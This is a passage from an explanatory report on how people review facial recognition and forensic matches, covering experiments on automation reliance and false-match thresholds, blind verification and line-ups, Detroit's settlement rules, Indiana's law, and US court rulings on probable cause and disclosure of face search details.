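The experiment could hardly have shown that trust is dangerous, because the software was wrong on only two of the 40 assisted pairs. Anyone who accepted every answer the software gave would have scored 95%. In a police search for someone not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the same trusting reviewer would accept an innocent person. Mueller and colleagues also found no link between people's general trust in AI and how much they gained from the software, so the effect of trust may depend on how researchers ask about it.

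Reviewers with a queue of travellers or cases may have little time for each comparison. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer. They then saw the result from software that was 92.3% accurate and gave a final answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the final one. The gain was largest after two seconds, from about 63% to 78%, compared with about 68% to 80% after ten seconds.

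People changed their answers more often under time pressure, partly because more of their first answers were wrong and so conflicted with the software's. They did not accept significantly more of the software's errors, but it made only two at each viewing time, too few to rule out an increase. The faces also disappeared before the software's answer was shown, so people could not look again at a pair when they disagreed with it, whereas real reviewers usually can.

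People were much less likely to change their first answer when they were sure of it. When they had marked it as a guess, they switched to the software's answer on 30% of the pairs where the software was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had marked it "definitely", they switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the software was right or wrong. Their confidence was not a reliable reason to keep an answer, because only 74% of their "definitely" answers were correct before they saw the software's verdict.

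### False matches at three thresholds

In most of the experiments on pairs of faces, the researchers had created the software's errors, or the software made none. Edakoth and colleagues used only real false matches, from four commercial algorithms. They compared good photographs of 2,087 people and selected pairs of different people from three score bands. Pairs in the lowest band scored above the threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000 but below the threshold for one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest from one in 100,000 to one in a million. From each band, they took the three highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm, excluding twins.

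The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet. Nine pairs were false matches, three from each band, and the other three showed the same person on different days. People answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit and saw no score or verdict from the software, so the results measure how well people compare these faces without its influence.

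Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the strictest, so the share of errors they missed more than doubled. The paper also states that detection "dropped by more than half", but its own figures show a fall from only about 91% to 79%. Reviewers accepted just 67% of the true matches. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which made reviewers look better at catching false matches and worse at recognising true ones.

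These rates show how much a reviewer's agreement strengthens the evidence for a match. In the lowest band, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 67 divided by 8.5, or about 8. In the strictest band, it is 67 divided by 21, or about 3. If the odds were even before the review, an acceptance in the strictest band would raise the probability of a true match to only about 76%. A rejection is also weak evidence, since reviewers rejected a third of the true matches. The true matches in the test were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold, so these ratios apply to difficult pairs.

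The algorithm mattered too, even though all four had similar error rates. In the strictest band, the published measures of sensitivity and bias imply that people wrongly accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Some algorithms' mistakes are apparently more convincing to people, but each figure rests on only three pairs of faces, so different pairs might change the order.

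Edakoth and colleagues call the harder review an unintended consequence of stricter security settings. Even with harder review, moving the threshold from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would reduce the number of false matches that get past both the software and the reviewers by a factor of about 40. The software's false matches fall by a factor of 100, while the share that gets past reviewers rises about two and a half times.

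A search of a national database could be harder for reviewers than this test, because it returns closer lookalikes. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that reviewers who also see the word "match" may do even worse.

### Real casework

Few participants in these face experiments compared faces for a living. Most took part online for a few pounds or dollars, and their answers had no legal consequences. The experiments therefore cannot show whether higher stakes would make reviewers more careful, or more willing to accept a candidate in a serious case that has no other leads.

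Specialist face examiners generally outperform the public, and some evidence suggests they are also more cautious about declaring a match. Other professionals may be no better than the public. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores from 57% to 95%. Many searches also happen without a trained examiner. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

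Skill in comparing faces also doesn't guarantee resistance to bias. In a mock crime scene experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues (2019), biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. The task was not face comparison, but this result and the fingerprint experiments give little reason to expect that training alone would prevent bias.

Most of the experiments used clear photographs. Barragan and colleagues (2022) found that people moved further towards the software's answer when masks covered part of the faces. Blurred police images may have the same effect, since they also make the comparison harder. This would be a problem because the software is also less accurate on such images.

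The proportion of mismatched pairs also affects how many mismatches people catch. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. Impostors at a passport gate are much rarer than that, so officers may miss an even larger share. On a candidate list from a police search, nearly every face belongs to the wrong person, and the danger is that the reviewer expects one of them to be right. Edakoth and colleagues used nine mismatches in every 12 pairs, which may have encouraged people to answer "different" and made them look better at catching errors.

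### When a confident machine is less persuasive

People do not always accept a confident machine's judgment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to decide whether written statements were truthful. The statements described events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. An invented AI system gave its verdict on a slider that also showed its confidence. The system was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

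When the system judged a statement to be a lie, people moved the rating an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it judged a statement truthful, they moved the rating only 5 points towards "lie". The limits of the scale explain some of this, because a verdict near one end leaves room to move in only one direction. But they do not explain why people's corrections grew with the system's confidence only when it judged a statement to be a lie.

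The rejections made people less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored 0.76.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to call somebody a liar. Reviewers might be similarly reluctant to confirm a face match, which can also be an accusation, but 74% of people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment accused an innocent man in the task with scores. In Mueller's experiment, a higher score made people more confident of a match. Judging faces may differ from judging lies because reviewers can see a resemblance for themselves but have little to check when deciding whether someone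 is lying.

The 373 participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers had excluded another 120, nearly all for failing attention checks. With those people included, there was no longer significant evidence that the effect of confidence on accusations depended on the system's accuracy. The experiment is still a useful warning against assuming that reviewers of every kind of AI output are too trusting.

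### Combining independent ratings

In all the experiments with software output, the person made the final decision. Another method is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them with a formula. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, analysed ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners. They converted the software's scores to the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair.

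Suppose a rating of 5 means "surely the same person" and 1 means "surely different". The software rates a same-person pair 3.0 and a different-person pair 3.4, which ranks them in the wrong order. If a person rates them 5 and 1, the averages are 4.0 and 2.2, which ranks them correctly. On other pairs, the software's ratings can correct the person's mistakes in the same way. Averaging works best when the person and the software make different mistakes and their wrong ratings are near the middle of the scale.

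Averaging a person's rating with the software's also works only if the two are similarly accurate. The software had an AUC of 0.947. AUC here means the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair. Averaging tended to help when the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the software's, so even someone who scored 0.855 alone could improve the result. Less accurate people usually made it worse. When the researchers paired everyone with the software, the average AUC rose to 0.962, but about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the software alone. Using the software's rating alone in place of the weaker pairings raised the average to 0.969, and no result fell below 0.947.

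In a second test with 184 people, the useful gap was twice as large, at 0.188, so an agency would have to measure its own reviewers and software rather than copy either number. The researchers also chose each cut-off using the same answers they used to measure the benefit, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new faces.

The main test used a network published in 2015. Carragher and Hancock's later network made no mistakes on a longer version of the same test, so averaging could not improve its score. Averaging is more promising for images that current software still gets wrong, but these two tests don't show how well it would work on blurred police stills or long candidate lists.

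Two well-matched people can do as well as a person paired with software. In the main test, the best way of pairing people gave an average AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.946 for random pairs. In the second test, the best human pairings did slightly worse than selective pairing with software, partly because every weak performer still needed a partner.

An averaged rating is not a probability, so an agency would have to calibrate it like any other score. A simple average also gives no special weight to a detail that settles the question. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. A reviewer who sees a scar on the suspect's face and none on the culprit's needs a way to stop the match, however high the software's score.

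## Records of safeguards in use

Forensic laboratories and police forces have adopted rules on what an examiner sees, who checks the result and what evidence police need before an arrest. Their records mostly show whether staff followed the rules, and a few also measure errors. Nobody appears to have published a count of wrongful arrests or convictions before and after any of these safeguards took effect.

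### What the examiner sees

Under linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the trace before seeing anything from a suspect. With a fingerprint, the examiner marks the minutiae on the latent print, saves that record, and only then opens the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the first reading but has to record the change separately. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) extends the idea to other information, so that the least biasing and most objective material should come first. A detective, for example, would watch the security footage before reading a witness's statement.

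The FBI laboratory moved towards having examiners study the mark before the comparison print after the Mayfield error, partly because the Inspector General had found circular reasoning. The clearest benefit of this order is a record that someone else can check, such as the seven minutiae that exposed Green's changes. Nobody has shown whether this order also prevents wrong identifications in casework. The 2011 fingerprint study cannot settle this, because every examiner in it saw the mark first.

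Laboratories can also keep irrelevant case information from examiners. *Science serving justice* cites a tool that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into use to manage the risk that such information will sway examiners. This is evidence that procedure changed, but not that examiners made fewer errors. Somebody has to read the case file and decide what to withhold, and a small laboratory may not have anyone to spare. The effort is most worthwhile for poor traces, because irrelevant information sways examiners more when the comparison is difficult.

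Some fingerprint examiners also want to hide how the software rated each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka quote a proposal to remove the scores and shuffle the candidate list, so that no print benefits from being listed first. But the ranking is informative, and without it a reviewer has to give every candidate equal time. As a compromise, the reviewer could record a judgement on each shuffled candidate before seeing the scores. No agency seems to have published casework results for either approach.

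A search unit can also refuse poor images. Detroit's examiners must reject a probe image of "unsuitable" quality, though the rule lets them decide what that means. St. Louis relied on a warning in the manual for its face search program that an image "needs to be high quality", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Detectives still searched with a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, which led to the wrongful arrest of Christopher Gatlin.

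### Blind verification

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind verification of firearms comparisons at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has its own board and mainly serves the Houston police. The section manager hides the first examiner's notes and conclusion from the second, then compares their answers. If the answers differ, the examiners discuss the case. If they still disagree, a third examiner repeats the work.

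By the end of 2018 the examiners had completed 40 blind verifications. In eight of them, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions, and they settled all eight by discussion. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner can read the first one's notes, so some of these disagreements would probably have gone unnoticed.

The one-in-five figure measures how often the two examiners disagreed, not how often one of them was wrong. They may have differed only over whether to call a comparison inconclusive, and a discussion can favour the more senior person rather than the one who is right. Managers also chose which cases to verify this way, and the second examiners knew they were doing a blind check. The work takes staff time, and in 2018 the firearms section aimed for only one such case a month.

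Detroit requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve every face search lead, but its directive does not require them to work blind. They can therefore repeat the first examiner's mistake, as the FBI's verifier may have done with Mayfield's print.

### Blind line-ups

In a blind line-up, the officer in charge does not know which photograph shows the suspect, because an officer who knows can steer a witness, even by accident. The Indiana Lawyer's *State legislation would change police lineups* reports that 27 states and the US Justice Department use four practices recommended by the Innocence Project, including blind line-ups.

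Field trials with real witnesses cannot show how often people pick an innocent suspect, because researchers seldom know for certain who is guilty. They can count how often witnesses pick a filler, which is always a mistake. In an Illinois pilot that Sheri Mecklenburg reported in 2006, witnesses in blind line-ups picked the suspect about 45% of the time and a filler about 9% of the time. In ordinary line-ups, the figures were about 60% and 3%.

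Blind line-ups may have looked worse in those figures because officers who knew the suspect steered witnesses towards him in the ordinary line-ups, or failed to record hesitant picks of fillers. The blind line-ups also showed photographs one at a time, while the ordinary ones showed them all together, so the trial could not separate the effects of the two changes.

Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, and his colleagues reported a better-controlled trial in 2011, with 497 line-ups in four American police departments. All the line-ups were blind, and the trial varied only whether witnesses saw the photographs one at a time or together. Witnesses who saw them one at a time picked a filler in about 12% of line-ups, compared with 18% for those who saw them together, and the two groups picked the suspect about equally often. These results are good evidence for showing photographs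 one at a time, but the trial cannot measure the effect of blindness because it included no line-ups that weren't blind.

A supposedly impartial officer ran Gatlin's line-up, but the detectives stayed in the room. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He discarded Gatlin's photograph and pointed to another man, but a detective then prompted him until he chose Gatlin. A body camera recorded the line-up, and a judge who watched the video in 2024 ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification.

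Even a properly blind line-up does not solve the problem of the lookalike, since a witness needs no prompting to pick him.

### Why "investigative lead only" policies fail

Many agencies rely on a written warning that a match is only an investigative lead. The ACLU of Minnesota notes that the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and that Detroit put a similar warning in its policy in September 2019. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match.

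The Washington Post found 75 American police departments that used face recognition, and 23 of them supplied records detailed enough to check. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. These 23 may not be typical of all departments, and the figure does not measure what share of arrests lacked such evidence.

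An officer can read a warning label on a result, agree with it and still apply for a warrant, and the case file will not show whether the warning made any difference. If the safeguard is a required step, the case cannot proceed until somebody produces something others can check, such as a written account of where the suspect was that day. The safeguard is stronger still if a second person must approve the account and can refuse.

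The step also has to rule out lookalikes. Detroit's 2019 policy already required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit, but a close lookalike can pass both checks.

### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams's lawsuit led to a stricter rule for Detroit police, who may no longer arrest anyone, or request a warrant, based on a face search result alone or combined only with a line-up. They need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as phone records or DNA. The rule is part of a settlement in which the city did not admit liability, contained in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

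The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented Williams, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the rest of the procedure. The main terms are:

- Before requesting a warrant, a detective must document the independent evidence, and two supervisors must approve it.
- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a search result alone. Line-ups must be blind, show one photograph at a time and leave out the photograph that the search returned. Nobody may tell the witness about the search, and the witness must state how confident they are.
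- All officers receive training in the new rules, and investigators who use face searches receive more detailed training on the risks, including higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit past cases in which a search led to an arrest or warrant, from February 2017 to August 2023. If it finds one without independent evidence, it must tell the prosecutor.

Police may run searches only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, and any warrant request for a person found through a search must come with a report on that search. The report must include a warning that the result will "always be false" if the culprit has no photograph in the database. The search paperwork must also list any edits to the probe image and the number of other photographs of the candidate in the database, which can help expose a chance resemblance.

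The court can enforce these terms until June 2028, and the department may not weaken them before then. Breaking the face recognition policy counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal.

BridgeDetroit reported that Detroit police ran 115 searches in 2020, and Biometric Update reported 136 in 2021 and 100 in 2023. The number fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules. Some of it came before the settlement, but the steepest part came in the year of the settlement and the year after.

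The share of searches that produced a lead also fell, from 60% in 2020 to 11% (one of nine) in 2025. Examiners may have become more cautious, or they may now receive only the hardest cases, but nine searches are too few to determine the reason.

It is also too early to say whether each search has become safer. The three known wrongful arrests in Detroit all came before the settlement. Even if all three had resulted from the 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023, the rate would be one per 117 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would produce about 0.3 wrongful arrests, so the absence of a new case is weak evidence that searches are safer. The fall in searches does mean that fewer people are exposed to a false match.

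The number of identifications missed because of the safeguards is also unknown. The Michigan State Police, which runs searches for other agencies, argues on its website that a ban would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. Detroit's rules are not a ban, but some culprits may have escaped because police ran 91 fewer searches a year than in 2023. Detroit's police department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often searches led to an arrest or conviction.

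The audit should have produced some of those figures, because the auditors had to identify every arrest up to August 2023 that followed a lead and note the other evidence in each case. Such a list would be the best available record of what happened before the reform. A spokesperson said in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings.

### Indiana's rule

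Indiana has a narrower statewide rule. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. This helps prevent witnesses from repeating the software's mistake, as they tend to do in line-ups.

| | Detroit | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
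| Who must comply | One police department | Police throughout the state |
| Line-up after a match alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Arrest after a match alone | Forbidden | Not covered by this rule |
| Evidence required | Independent and reliable | "Other evidence" |
| Blind line-ups | Required | Not required |

An Indiana officer can compare the two photographs by eye and skip the line-up without breaking this rule. A committee also weakened the wording about evidence, replacing "basis, independent of" with "other evidence, in addition to" (Indiana General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 141*, 2025). The committee's version still required blind line-ups, but the final law does not (Sanford, *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, 2025).

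Indiana law requires officers to warn witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up, and to record how confident a witness is. If police break the line-up rules, the defendant can use the breach to argue that the witness was mistaken, which is a milder consequence than excluding the identification. The rules took effect in July 2025, and no figures on their results seem to be public.

Any corroboration rule needs to define corroboration. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence, and the ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to make clear that a line-up does not qualify. Detroit's rule settles that point, but neither Detroit nor Indiana specifies how strong the other evidence must be. In the earlier worked example, a match in a gallery of 38.5 million had a 2.4% chance of being correct. Suppose the culprit certainly drove a type of car that one person in ten owns,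 and police then learn that the suspect owns one. The probability rises only to about 20%, even though the evidence is independent and reliable.

A strict corroboration rule will also delay some correct arrests, because some uncorroborated matches are certainly right and police would have to take time to confirm them. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases after matches without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, though a plea does not prove that the match was right. The local prosecutor told The Washington Post that officers should be free to use common sense.

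### Blind tests in ordinary casework

Corroboration rules apply to individual cases. Houston's laboratory also tests its whole system by adding invented cases to the normal workload. Examiners know the tests exist but not which cases are tests.

For a fingerprint test, staff volunteers first register their prints in the local police database under false names. The laboratory's quality division then prepares marks from the same fingers, invents a burglary or car theft, and submits the evidence with the name of a real police officer who has agreed to help. By 2018 the division aimed to make such tests 5% of each section's work.

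Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory completed 901 of these checks between September 2015 and the end of 2018, including the 40 blind firearms verifications. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". Analysts received a gift card if they correctly identified a test and paid a dollar if they were wrong, which gave them a reason to report their suspicions. The division learned from these reports how to make better tests.

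The laboratory judged all 901 cases satisfactory. A case counted as satisfactory even if a fingerprint search failed to return the person who left the mark, because the examiner had not overlooked that person in the search results.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises results for 376 prints in 144 blind cases over two years. It reports that examiners made no false identifications but found no match for 41% of the prints, although the right person was always in the database. The search had returned the right candidate in only two of these misses. The other misses, about 150, came from the software or from how the examiner had entered the print.

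Examiners looked through about 150 candidate lists that did not include the right person and never identified the wrong person. By PCAST's method, the true rate of false identifications in that situation could still be as high as 2%. The searches also used a local database, and a national one would contain closer lookalikes.

The researchers rated the quality of each print with software. The results for the 373 prints in this part of the analysis were:

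| Print quality | Prints | Correct | Missed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

A minimum quality rule can also prevent correct conclusions. If the laboratory had refused all the "ugly" prints, it would have lost 39 of its 191 correct conclusions, about a fifth, without preventing any false identifications, because there were none. Poor images may be more dangerous in face searches, where less careful reviewers choose among closer lookalikes. An agency should therefore measure how many correct conclusions a limit would lose and how many false identifications it would prevent before setting one.

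Blind testing needs little equipment but a lot of labour. In 2018, supplies for the fingerprint section's blind tests cost $20, compared with $6,060 for the ordinary proficiency tests it bought. Toxicology supplies cost $28,901, mostly for prepared blood samples. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. It also needs the police to supply case numbers and old evidence.

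The tests led to two changes in procedure, one after an analyst only partially captured text messages and another after staff missed a request for fingerprint work. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce error rates by up to 46%, but Houston has no comparable error rate from before 2015. They also cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more mistakes on disguised samples than on declared ones, which is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on an announced test.

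### Independent investigation and the duty to notify

The Texas legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005 to investigate negligence and misconduct in forensic laboratories. It is an outside body because a laboratory that finds an error may be tempted to keep it quiet. Laboratories must report their own serious failures to the commission, and others can file complaints. The commission can also question a whole method, and in 2016 it recommended that courts stop using bite mark comparisons until research had validated them.

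The commission publishes its findings and recommendations, but these don't show how many wrongful convictions it has prevented. The commission also depends on somebody noticing a problem, whereas Houston's tests can find one before anyone complains.

Texas also had to deal with statistics that changed after people had been convicted. In 2015 the FBI corrected errors in the population data that laboratories used for DNA calculations. The corrections themselves had little effect, but when Texas laboratories recalculated old results for DNA mixtures, they also applied newer interpretation methods, and some statistics became much weaker. The commission helped organise a review and notify convicted people whose cases might be affected.

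Notice of an error does not always reach the accused. Houston's laboratory is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that requires laboratories to notify customers, where necessary, about faulty work. In a criminal case, the customer is usually the police or the prosecutor. Under Detroit's audit, the department likewise has to notify the prosecutor but not the person it arrested.

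### Logs, registers and notices for face searches

The Detroit Police Department already publishes a basic log of its facial recognition searches. The *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives the number of searches, the crimes, the source of the probe images, and the race and gender of the people in them. For 2025, up to December 28, it lists nine searches, all for Black men. Seven of the images came from security cameras. One search produced a lead, and the department recorded no policy violations.

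The report shows how often police search and for whom, but not whether the lead was right. A fuller internal log would store the probe image, the software version, the threshold and the whole candidate list with its scores, and later add any arrest and the outcome of the case. Investigators could then rerun a disputed search, much as laboratories recalculated the DNA results affected by the STRmix fault. The log would also hold sensitive data about many innocent people, so the agency would have to limit access and delete old entries.

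An agency could copy Houston's blind tests by submitting photographs of volunteers as if they came from real cases. Only some of the volunteers should be in the gallery, because searches for the others show how often reviewers forward an innocent lookalike as a lead. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1% of such searches, the agency would need to run about 300 of them without a false lead. Detroit, with nine real searches in a year, could not hide that many tests among them, but a state search unit with a larger workload might.

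Error registers exist too, but they depend largely on publicity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry for wrongful arrests based on The Washington Post's investigation. Arrests that no reporter or lawyer discovers will be missing from it. A better register would require agencies to report every false lead that resulted in police questioning or arresting someone, even if they corrected the mistake within hours. Agencies may resist if each report could lead to a lawsuit. Aviation regulators have addressed a similar fear by partly protecting people who report mistakes promptly, and police regulators could try the same for honest errors.

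For face search, the equivalent of the Texas DNA review would be a notice issued whenever a test changes an algorithm's known error rate. The notice should state the software version, the threshold, the type of image, the groups of people affected, and the old and new rates, and it should go to every agency that used that version. Each agency would then find the affected searches in its log and tell prosecutors and defendants if the change could matter to their cases. An agency with many searches could not review them all by hand, so it would have to start with those that led to an arrest or charge. It can identify these from the log only if officers have entered the outcomes.

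## Courts and legislation: what must be disclosed and what a match can justify

Detroit's police accepted their corroboration rule to settle a lawsuit, and the rule does not bind other departments. Elsewhere in the United States, the limits on what police may do with a match come from the Constitution, the rules of evidence and a few state laws. Courts are still deciding how these apply to face searches.

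### When a match is enough for an arrest

The US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to see a fair probability that the suspect committed the crime. That probability doesn't have to exceed 50%, and the Supreme Court has declined to put a figure on it. In the earlier worked example, a match on its own had a 2.4% chance of being right, which would surely be too low. Once other evidence had reduced the number of possible suspects, the chance was 99.9%. A judge who reads only the word "match" in a warrant application cannot tell which of these situations applies.

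Alain Vizcay Osorio sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, whom he blames for his arrest. The case concerns a match that no other evidence supported. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless they violated a right already clearly established in law.

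A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, but not if the officer knowingly or recklessly left out facts that would have changed the judge's decision. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. This part of the ruling may matter most to other officers, because Meredith treated the origin of a match as something the judge needs to know. Robert Dillon's lawyers make a similar complaint about the application for his arrest.

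The Osorio ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would be a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he may still produce evidence that he had other grounds for the arrest. Other federal trial judges do not have to follow the decision.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a carjacking. They had run a face search on video from a petrol station and put an old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Woodruff sued LaShauntia Oliver, the officer who prepared the arrest warrant. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for Oliver without a trial in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). At summary judgment, a plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and has to point to evidence.

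Levy called the arrest and Woodruff's ten hours in jail "troubling for many reasons", as Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* reports. But she found that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. Oliver was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

The two rulings are easy to reconcile in law. Courts have long accepted a witness's identification as probable cause unless the officer has an evident reason to doubt it. Oliver had such an identification, and on Osorio's account Kilmer had none. But the difference in the strength of the evidence is much smaller, because a witness's pick adds little when a face search supplied the suspect.

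The American Civil Liberties Union raised a related objection in a brief supporting Woodruff. It argued that the unreliable search had tainted the investigation that followed, so police lacked probable cause (summarised in ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). Levy's decision can be defended because a damages suit tests what one officer could reasonably have believed in 2023, when few officers knew why these line-ups go wrong. That defence will weaken as more officers learn why. For now, an officer who reads both rulings might conclude that adding a line-up is the way to make a bare match safe in court, even though a line-up is about the worst available check on a face search.

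Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal. Michigan and Kentucky share a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, so a published decision there on either case would bind trial judges in both states.

### What the prosecution must hand over

A defendant who wants to dispute a match needs to know how police obtained it. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case, that prosecutors had to give the defendant thirteen items of information about the facial recognition search that made him a suspect. These included the software's error rates, the probe image and any edited copies, up to twenty names from the candidate list with their scores, the analyst's qualifications and the source code.

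The state's Supreme Court reconsidered that list in June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a unanimous opinion by Justice Fasciale (2026). Miles was charged with shooting Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in 2021. A confidential informant, who had not seen the shooting, watched footage recorded about two blocks away and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". He gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer saved the profile picture, ran a face search with it and reported a "positive match" for Miles.

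The prosecution later gave the defence four pages of results, which appear to come from two searches. In one, Miles ranked eighth of ten. In the other, the first five results were photographs of him, and five other people ranked below.

The two lists support different conclusions, and the phrase "positive match" obscured both that difference and the doubts about how the results were produced. In the National Physical Laboratory's test with good photographs, the right person almost always ranked first, so eighth place suggests that the picture was poor or showed somebody else. Five photographs of one man at the top of a list are much better evidence, provided that the search used the Instagram picture. If the officer had searched with a police photograph of Miles instead, the result would show only that the software recognises Miles. The New Jersey State Police found no record of a request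 in the case, and the public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

Police then showed other footage and stills to Miles's sister, a former girlfriend and two other people. His sister and the former girlfriend identified him, but nobody identified him as the gunman. Even a correct face match would only have identified the person in a profile picture.

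Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway. The court disagreed and required them to disclose two kinds of information:

- what the tools were, including the software's maker and version, the database, the operator, and performance measures such as published error rates
- how police used them, including the original and edited probe images, the pictures that "matched", and the scores or ranks with the scale they were on

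Fasciale said the defence could use the second kind of information to question the identifications, to attack the quality of the investigation, and to argue that someone else was guilty. The last use is the hardest to judge, because a higher-ranked stranger may just be a closer lookalike. But the seven results ranked above Miles do undermine an officer's claim to have found a positive match.

The requirement to disclose the scale could also prevent the kind of misunderstanding that arose from Dillon's "93% match".

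*State v. Pickett* (2021), an earlier New Jersey ruling on DNA software, set the test for disclosing proprietary information such as source code. The side that wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. Judges consider how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it, and whether a protective order could guard the company's secrets. Arteaga had a detailed declaration from an expert. In Miles's case, the trial judge had ordered disclosure of all thirteen items without going through these steps, and Miles's own lawyer told the Supreme Court, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." The court therefore reversed the order to disclose the source code but allowed Miles to ask for it again.

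The defendant may lose little by not seeing the source code. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, which a defence expert could not interpret by reading the program. Testing the same version of the software on pictures of known people that resemble the probe image would be more useful. Arteaga's expert made a similar request, for the model, its training data and its performance on images like the one in the case.

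EPIC, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, reads the decision more broadly than the court wrote it. Its *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes a duty to disclose any use of the technology in criminal cases. Fasciale rejected a fixed checklist and decided on the facts, though he said this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases". He also relied on New Jersey's disclosure rules, which are unusually generous. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) set the constitutional duty that applies in every state, which covers evidence that is favourable to the accused and important to the outcome. A prosecutor elsewhere may argue that a candidate list is neither.

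The prosecution has to disclose the error rates that exist, but it does not have to test the software on pictures like the probe image. If nobody has run such a test, a judge cannot obtain the missing error rate by ordering more documents. The defence then learns that the uncertainty is unknown, which is still better than being given a percentage that wrongly appears to measure it.

### What a jury may hear

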